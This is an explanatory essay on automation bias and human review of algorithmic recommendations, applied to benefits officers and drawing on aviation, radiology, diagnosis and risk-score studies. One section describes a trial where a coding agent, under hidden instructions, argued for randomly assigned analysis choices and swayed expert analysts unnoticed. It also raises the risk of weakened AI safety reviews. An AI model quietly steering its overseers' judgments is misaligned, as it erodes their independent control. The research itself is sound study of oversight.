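In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who did a simple flight simulation with an automated aid to students who did it without one. The aid signalled when something needed a response. The researchers told participants that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. They then made the aid fail in two ways.

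The aid sometimes failed to flag a real event. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, but students with one responded to only 59%. Missing an event because the machine gave no prompt is called an omission error. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed it about 65% of the time. Following such a recommendation is called a commission error. The omission figures are stronger evidence of harm because they include a direct comparison with unaided students. Unaided students received no false recommendations, so the 65% has no such baseline.

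A benefits officer could make either error. If the software recommends paying a fraudulent claim and raises no warning, missing the fraud resembles an omission error, because nothing prompts the officer to look. The software might instead recommend suspension when a letter in the file explains the suspicious deposit, and the officer would then have to reject an explicit recommendation.

Professional pilots also act on false automated alerts. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, an automated alert falsely reported an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. In interviews, the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine based on such an alert alone.

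Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They use "complacency" to mean monitoring an automatic system too little, which happens mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias occurs when people make decisions with advice from an aid, and it can produce both omission and commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey think the two overlap, because people often follow bad advice without looking at the evidence against it. People can also make this mistake after reading a gauge that contradicts the advice, if they don't take in what it means.

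Their review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Two people working together were also susceptible, which is a concern where oversight relies on a second signature. Expertise can still help. In one comparison, pilots with a few hundred hours of flying detected more automation failures than people who had never flown, although both groups showed complacency. In at least one experiment, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

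### Situation awareness

When an automatic system fails, the operator must not only notice the failure but also know what is going on, which Mica Endsley calls situation awareness. Endsley defines it as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness. Participants made decisions in a navigation task, some alone and others with an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. For some, the program only made suggestions. At higher levels of automation, it acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or acted by itself. Then the program failed, and everyone had to continue without it.

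People who had been using the automation took longer to make their first decisions without it, especially after full automation. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as people who had worked without it, but had understood them less well. Because everyone had the same information available, Endsley and Kiris think the main reason was the change from actively working out a decision to passively following one. Similarly, in file review, an officer who approves a finished recommendation may remember what the file says without having worked out whether it supports suspension.

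In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for the same trade-off. They ranked systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does and how far it goes beyond gathering information towards acting on it. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's situation awareness and made them worse at recovering when the system failed. The losses were greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In a benefits office, that is roughly the difference between software that highlights conflicting income records and software that recommends suspending payment.

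Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged this conclusion in 2020. They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant control room and did not find the expected trade-offs. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not properly tested the trade-off.

Neither side's evidence settles what happens in offices. The meta-analysis covers more experiments, but many tasks in this literature take an hour to learn. Nuclear operators work in teams, train for years and follow written procedures, any of which might protect them. Most benefits officers probably fall between the participants in these experiments and nuclear operators. The safest conclusion is that more automation can make recovery harder, by an amount that depends on the job and the training.

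### From cockpits to case files

The vigilance decrement probably applies least well to claims review. Klein and Feltmate report that the British psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the research in 1971, found no decline in detection when the signal stayed visible. A claim file stays visible, and the officer can usually take a break between files. The officer must also act on each claim, whereas a person watching the clock could go minutes without responding. Officers still get tired, but Mackworth's half hour is not a sensible limit for a reviewing shift.

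The low-prevalence effect is a better guide, because it occurs when people examine one case at a time for as long as they like. The mammogram study adds evidence from experts doing their real job. But a radiologist knows what a tumour tends to look like, whereas the officer may be unable to tell a wrong recommendation from a right one until they read the bank letter. Reviewers may be worse at finding kinds of errors they have never been told to expect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla in one scan, and only four of the radiologists reported it.

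Complacency depends on competing work, so it should also occur when an officer has other duties. But checking a recommendation can take an officer much more effort than checking a gauge takes a pilot. A pilot can read the gauge at a glance, so one who misses a failure usually hasn't looked. An officer might need ten minutes with a file to check one recommendation, and may skip the check for lack of time. Laboratory studies in which the correct information is perfectly reliable and takes no effort to get, as in Skitka and colleagues' work, cannot show how people behave when it is ambiguous and takes effort to get.

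The experiments also last hours, while a reviewing job lasts years. Participants have little reason to care about a simulated engine, and the researchers arrange enough failures to measure. Real officers have more at stake, which should make them more attentive, but they may go for months without recognising an error, which should make them less so. A 33% detection rate in a simulator therefore can't easily be converted into a catch rate for a benefits office.

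### When relying on a good machine is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they check a system less often than they should, given how often it fails and what else needs their attention. A missed failure does not prove that someone monitored badly, because even an operator who divides their time perfectly between a reliable machine and an unreliable one will miss some of the reliable machine's failures.

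Searching less when there is little to find is generally sensible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares it to picking blueberries, where a good picker leaves a bush once it yields less than the average bush, even though some berries remain. The stricter threshold in the low-prevalence effect can also be sensible, because the best threshold rises as errors become rarer. But a stricter threshold is harmful when missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm, as with cancer.

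In the earlier example, the officer corrected 120 errors in 1,000 claims with the older software but only 12 with the better version. If each check takes ten minutes, the officer makes one correction for every 1.4 hours of checking with the older software and one for every 14 hours with the better version. An officer with claimants waiting could reasonably decide that the time would be better spent on other work.

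This defence does not cover people who follow a recommendation when a perfectly reliable gauge in front of them contradicts it, as Skitka's students did. It also assumes that the person deciding how much to check is the one who suffers from the errors. When an officer skips a check to save ten minutes, the claimant loses the rent money if the decision is wrong. And reliance is rational only while the machine remains as good as the person believes. If an update makes the software worse, an officer who has stopped checking may be among the last to find out.

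## Experiments on catching wrong recommendations

To measure catch rates and false override rates, researchers need cases with known answers and a machine that gets some of them wrong. If they also score the person and the machine working separately, they can tell whether review produces augmentation, synergy or neither.

### People and machines, apart and together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that made this three-way comparison. The experiments appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, as the benefits officer does. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the analysis includes 370 separate results.

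Because the experiments scored performance on different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), adjusted slightly for small samples. Suppose officers working alone judge 80 of 100 claims correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If officers with software average 85, g is about 0.5.

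| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the person alone was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the machine alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On the officers' scale, an officer using software would decide about six more claims per hundred correctly than an officer working alone. But the pair would still get about two fewer right per hundred than the better of the two would alone.

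The bottom row of the table matters most for oversight. Agencies usually buy software because they expect it to judge claims better than their staff do. In experiments where the machine was better than people, adding a person made the results worse than the machine's results alone. Where people were better than the machine, the combination outperformed both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

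### Hotel reviews and birds

In two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), online workers either sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake or identified birds in photographs.

| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

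People judging on their own whether hotel reviews were fake did little better than chance. The machine's advice helped them, but they would have done better by copying it every time. When the task was identifying birds, people and the machine together did better than either did alone.

The "machine" was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had chosen. It was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items that each participant saw, but on only 40% or 20% of the items in two weak spots, such as a pair of similar woodpeckers. On birds, participants using the machine were more accurate than either the person or the machine alone only when they also saw a warning about these weak spots. Without the warning, participants using the machine identified those woodpeckers less accurately than people who had no machine.

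Similar warnings did not help people judge the suspect hotel reviews, although acting on them should have been easy. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who knows that the machine is right only 20% of the time on a certain kind of review can reverse its answer. A participant who did this for both kinds of review on which the machine did poorly, and followed the machine on the rest, would have judged 26 of 30 reviews (87%) correctly. People seem reluctant to override a doubtful recommendation when they have no answer of their own to replace it with.

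### How far the averages apply

Results vary widely across the 106 experiments. About 98% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular office. Some of the variation comes from the type of task. Synergy was negative (−0.27) in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which produced about 85% of the results. It was positive (0.19) when people created something, such as a text or an image, but there were too few of those results to rule out zero.

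Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of a task in advance, so the analysis provides little evidence about that arrangement. The figure for augmentation may also be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of a similar bias for synergy. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that they found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

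Few of those experiments used language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers newer research with a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Augmentation averaged 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Their average synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 without the experiments that fitted the overall pattern worst. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the combination of positive augmentation and negative synergy is less likely to be peculiar to older software.

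Among the newer studies, synergy was higher in those where people and AI handled different parts of the work. Those studies may also have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have been the cause. The agents could also have misread some papers. The researchers checked only 30 at each stage, and a second model that rechecked the agents' work could have made the same mistakes.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

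These averages mix cases where the machine was right with cases where it was wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that separated the two. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast images, and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

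| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience helped, but even this group gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Over all 40 mammograms, these percentages imply that inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and very experienced ones about 71%. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, so review by the most experienced radiologists improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

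Dratsch and colleagues compared how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, but not how they did without suggestions. Radiologists might have misrated some of the 12 mammograms even without advice, so the gap between the columns may overstate how many errors the wrong suggestions caused.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The software failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The readers typically caught 71% of these when working alone and 39% when using the software. Missing a cancer that the software hasn't marked is an omission error, like those made by Skitka's students.

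The software also raised false alarms on 14 healthy cases, but readers correctly cleared more of these cases with the software (39%) than without it (21%). The software gave each area it marked a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers even though the software counted the case as suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so with the software, which had marked areas but scored them no higher than 35.

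Everyone read the cases alone first, so practice or the passing of time may have affected the second reading. Neither would easily explain why readers became worse on one kind of software error and better on the other.

In a smaller study of brain scans, false alarms from AI misled inexperienced readers but had no measured effect on very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans without aneurysms as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

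### Doctors advised by language models

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

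*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials with more encouraging results for augmentation. In one, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial found that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

These trials used the models' advice unaltered. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which researchers deliberately inserted errors. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

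Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors must have lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The doctors did not have to use the advice, but about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

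Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Doctors remained vulnerable to AI's weaknesses after taking a course on them, but the trial cannot show whether the course helped at all. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model and tested whether cues about its accuracy reduce the harm from flawed advice.

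How much doctors gain from a model's suggestions also depends on what they already know. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of this benefit.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to calculate how well doctors would perform as reviewers. In the experiment, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches and cites medical sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

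That is clear augmentation, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those (34%). CORA was right in the other 644, and the doctors reached a wrong answer in 67 of those (10%). By the break-even formula, reviewers with these rates would improve a machine's accuracy only if it was wrong in more than about 24% of cases. CORA was wrong in 12.5%, so the doctors' review would have lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points.

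CORA's citations influenced whether doctors trusted its answers over their own. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had first answered correctly, doctors who thought no citation supported CORA's answer kept their own 23 times out of 25. Doctors who thought a citation did support it kept their own only 8 times out of 23. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so some of this difference may arise because the questions with such citations were harder. Relying on citations was generally sensible, because CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support it, but doing so misled doctors when a source only appeared to support a wrong answer.

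### Relying too much and too little

In the same study, doctors kept or chose a wrong answer 67 times when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. People can therefore rely both too little and too much on the same machine, because they cannot reliably tell which of its outputs are wrong.

Suppose the benefits software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and the officer cannot tell from the files which ones. An officer who overrides one recommendation in five will override wrong and right ones at the same rate. The officer accepts 80 of the 100 errors, which looks like automation bias, and overrides 180 of the 900 right answers, which looks like algorithm aversion. If the agency tells the officer to trust the software more, and the officer overrides only one in 20, wrongful overrides fall to 45 but accepted errors rise to 95.

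Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 students to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The two kinds of recommendation were almost identical, and the students knew that both kinds were equally accurate on average.

Students chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its recommendation unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors than those with smaller ones, and changed them by less when they did. We would expect the opposite if students could recognize bad recommendations.

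The evidence that the adjustments did harm is weaker for algorithmic recommendations than for recommendations overall. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* reports that the loss of accuracy after algorithmic advice was not statistically significant. The students also had only a short profile to work from, with nothing like the bank letter that lets a benefits officer recognise a particular mistake.

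The students adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less than the human ones, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. That term became well known through a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, *Algorithm aversion*, which found that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Sele and Chugunova's students had been assured of the algorithm's average accuracy before they chose, which may be why they trusted it. Seeing individual mistakes may matter more than a general attitude to machines. If so, an officer might trust new software too much at first and then, after one embarrassing error, trust it too little.

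### Uneven reliance on risk scores

People may also rely on a machine differently depending on whom the decision concerns. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had online workers predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some of the workers a risk score. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that workers who saw the score were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. It contrasts this result with an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which a defendant's race did not affect people's predictions, so the evidence on race is mixed.

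If the effect is real, an audit of the software alone would miss it, because the disparity arises from how people use the score. An overall catch rate could also miss it. To find it, an agency would have to compare final decisions across groups, with and without the software. Green and Chen therefore argue that researchers should judge a risk score by whether it improves people's decisions, not just by how well it predicts.

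In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged several imaginary defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and incorrect help affected their judgments. Like the online workers in the other experiment, they were not judges, and their answers did not decide whether anyone went to jail. Neither experiment can show how large such effects would be in a courtroom, where lawyers may challenge the score and the judge must answer for the decision.

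### Volunteers, planted errors and low stakes

Many of these participants had little reason to try hard. Cabrera and colleagues paid workers $2 for about 15 minutes and offered no bonus for accuracy. In the 2026 meta-analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference. Experiments with such workers may underestimate how well trained officers catch wrong recommendations. But they may also overestimate it, because participants know that researchers are scoring them and finish within about an hour, whereas an officer may have already reviewed dozens of files that day.

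The machines in these experiments gave wrong answers unusually often. The share was 27% in Cabrera's tasks, 30% in Dratsch's second set of mammograms, 47% in Taib's cases and 50% for the doctors in Pakistan who received planted errors. Such high error rates give people more chances to become suspicious. Given the low-prevalence effect, reviewers of accurate software would probably catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

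High error rates also exaggerate the total damage from bad advice. If a wrong recommendation lowers a doctor's performance on a case by 28 points, errors in half of all cases lower average performance by 14 points, but errors in 2% of cases lower it by only about 0.6. At the 2% rate, in every 100 cases, reviewers who performed like Chanda's doctors would correct fewer than one error and change about ten right answers to wrong ones. In practice, they would probably learn to trust such an accurate machine and override it less.

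The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Doctors have more reason to check the advice when a mistake could harm a patient, but if they fear blame, they may find it safer to follow the machine. Written cases also limit participants to the information provided. The doctors could not examine the patient again, and Sele and Chugunova's students could not call the person in the profile. Real reviewers who have time can sometimes get the information that would reveal an error.

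Most participants also had no chance to learn when the machine tends to be wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

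The lack of feedback makes these experiments less informative about how well reviewers could perform, but it also makes them more realistic, since feedback is rare in a benefits office too. An agency could give officers feedback by investigating a random sample of decided claims and telling them what it found. The sample would have to include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because officers who hear only about their overrides would never learn which wrong recommendations they had accepted.

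## Experiments on judgments with no agreed right answer

Some automated decisions have no agreed right answer, so an agency cannot calculate a catch rate for them. If a claimant failed to report some wages while caring for a dying parent, one experienced officer might pay the benefit and another might suspend it, and no investigation could establish which officer was right. Agencies particularly want a person involved in such decisions because someone with authority ought to choose between the goals at stake.

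People usually expect much the same of experts who work with AI agents. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), they assume that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Usage records seem to support this assumption. In about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). But a transcript can show only that a person chose an approach, not whether they would have chosen it if the agent had suggested another.

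### Measuring influence without a right answer

Agreement alone also does not show that the software influenced the officers. If they accept 90% of its recommendations on hardship, they may be deferring to it, or they may have reached the same view themselves.

Researchers can separate the two by choosing at random what the machine recommends. Suppose 200 officers read the same file. For half of them the software recommends paying, and for the other half it recommends suspending. If 70% of the first group pay and only 40% of the second group do, the recommendation made a difference of about 30 percentage points. The two groups are alike on average, so only the recommendation or chance can explain the gap. This method does not require knowing which decision was right, so it cannot show whether the software's influence made the decisions better or worse.

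### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 analysts who practice causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. The analysts worked for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a paid advisory service. They used Claude Code to estimate how much the service helped, then recommended whether to expand or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

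Before reaching an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and a Chinese news report, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), gives the results for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
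| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not, or current levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those that joined, or the whole membership | 81% |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and argue for it as strongly as the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly supported the other option. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views.

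Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. That means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The effect of one recommendation compared with none would be about half as large on average, or 36 points.

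KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view first on 77% of the choices, so many of the analysts probably had no view of their own at that point. In 38 cases, the analyst had already stated a preference. Analysts then changed their preference 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code for the plan but argued for different options on two of the choices, and the analyst told it to go ahead with its recommendation.

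### From the method to the recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned view on the final recommendation, but this had less effect. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expanding it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's view had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

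There was less left to decide by that stage, because each of the four earlier choices could move the estimate by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. An analyst's recommendation therefore largely followed from which side of the threshold their estimate fell on. In a further analysis, the coin flips for those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and 82% is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict.

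In the benefits office, software might similarly suggest how many months of irregular earnings to average, whether a lodger counts as part of the household, and whether to treat a family loan as income. An officer who accepts every suggestion can then personally compare the total with the legal limit and feel that the decision is entirely their own. A second officer who checked the file for mistakes would find none, because every step is defensible. Turner observes that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls that its author barely considered.

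The result also casts some doubt on the idea that people have more control when they take part throughout. Chiodo and colleagues saw the most potential for safety in arrangements where the person answers several questions along the way. The analysts worked this way, which gave the agent four or five chances to influence them instead of one.

### Limits of the trial

Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they cannot pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after the first 17 participants had started, so they could have seen some results first. Early access to results is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, since almost any reasonable analysis of the same choices would find a large effect.

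The comparison with unaided analysts is much weaker. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose to work without the agent. Assessors who did not know which analysts had used it found serious method or coding errors in six of those 11 analyses (55%), against three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The unaided analysts also took longer, a median of 90 minutes against 65. But because they chose to work without the agent, they may have differed from the others in skill or approach. With only 11 people, the true error rate for analysts like them could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

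The gap in errors is still a reason not to treat the trial as an argument against using agents. An agent may well prevent mistakes in the parts of a job that have right answers while also deciding the parts that don't. Accuracy gains in experiments with a ground truth would not show this second effect.

Ordinary agents have no hidden instructions to argue for one side and might present the alternatives more fairly, but they do have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. In normal use, it would therefore push everyone the same way. Suppose many analysts each follow such an agent on 86% of choices, with each choice independent of the others. About 55% of them (0.86 to the fourth power) would make the same four choices, compared with about 6% if each choice were a coin flip. To readers, their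 reports would look like agreement among independent experts. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) describes the researchers' concern about such false consensus, which they think could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

The analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming, and the data were synthetic. An agricultural economist might have had firm views on whether yield per hectare is a sensible measure, just as an experienced hardship officer might have firm views on lodgers. Almost a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. Within the group, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. A sample of 50 would reveal only large differences, so expertise may help more than the trial could detect. Expertise did help the radiologists who received wrong ratings, but they had evidence on the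 screen that contradicted those ratings, whereas the analysts had two good options and an agent arguing for one of them.

### Scores that change what people care about

A machine can also influence a value judgment without recommending anything. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court assumed that a risk score gives judges better information and leaves the weighing to them. Green and Chen (2020) tested that assumption with 2,140 members of the public in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Participants acted as officials deciding whether to release defendants before trial and whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve weighing risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty or a family's need for a safe home.

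Seeing a risk score made people give risk more weight in the decision, which is different from correcting their estimate of the risk. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 40% chance that a claim is fraudulent but pays it because the family would otherwise lose their home. The software then displays a fraud score of 40. The officer has learned nothing new about the claim, but suspends the payment because the fraud risk now has a precise number and the family's hardship does not. Solove and Matsumi's complaint that machines give more weight to what is easy to count applies here to the person who reads the machine's output.

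Green and Chen warn that such shifts could increase racial disparities. If one group has higher scores on average, giving more weight to risk affects that group more, even if every score is accurate. They also warn that a government that introduces scores may change its policy without public debate. An agency that tested only whether its officers' fraud estimates had improved would miss such a change.

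These participants were not officials either, and real judges may have reasons to use scores that members of the public do not. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. In such cases, the decision partly determines how the judge uses the score. If a judge would have detained the defendant anyway and cites the score as support, randomising the score would show little effect on the decision, even though the score made the decision easier to defend and harder for the defendant to challenge.

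### The same advice under another label

Reviewers may treat identical advice differently depending on where they think it came from. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested this in a registered experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. Education experts graded student work after seeing a recommended grade. The researchers told some experts that the recommendation came from an AI system and others that the same recommendation came from a human grader.

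Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that what the researchers call the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger among experts who thought they were supervising AI. When the recommended grade was harsher than the expert would have given, experts raised it more if they believed a machine had chosen it. This would be a form of algorithm aversion, since experts were more willing to accept a harsh grade from a person. But Parker also suggests that the AI label can make experts less careful, which is hard to reconcile with this result. It is therefore clearer that the label affects experts' judgments than whether it makes them correct more or less.

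Even if an essay has no correct grade, an expert who judged only the essay would respond to both labels in the same way. The experiment can therefore detect a fault in the review without a ground truth for the grades, although it does not establish which label leads to the fairer grade. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who predicted test results, did the opposite and adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less than the human ones, so an agency could not assume that its officers would correct software more than they correct colleagues.

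In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some had a system programmed to be fair and others had one that discriminated, but both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. Participants' choices were less biased by gender when the system was fair, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the system.

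Reasonable managers can disagree about which of two applicants to hire, so the discrimination appears only across many decisions. Even a careful reader of one application would often have found nothing to object to, so the result is hard to blame on carelessness alone. Because these participants were professionals in the relevant fields, the result is more relevant to real oversight than experiments with online volunteers.

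### Persuasion or abdication

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts in the coin-flip trial followed the agent because its arguments convinced them or because accepting a suggestion was easier than weighing it.

After the task, the analysts explained each of their choices in writing, without access to the conversation. In these answers, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Average confidence was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had rejected its view at least once.

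The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it appears. The analysts were asked for reasons, and someone who has accepted a good argument normally gives the argument, not its source. People do often misjudge what influenced them. The Transmitter describes estate agents who relied on altered listing prices as heavily as students did but largely denied it. Even so, the analysts could have been honestly persuaded and still not mentioned the agent.

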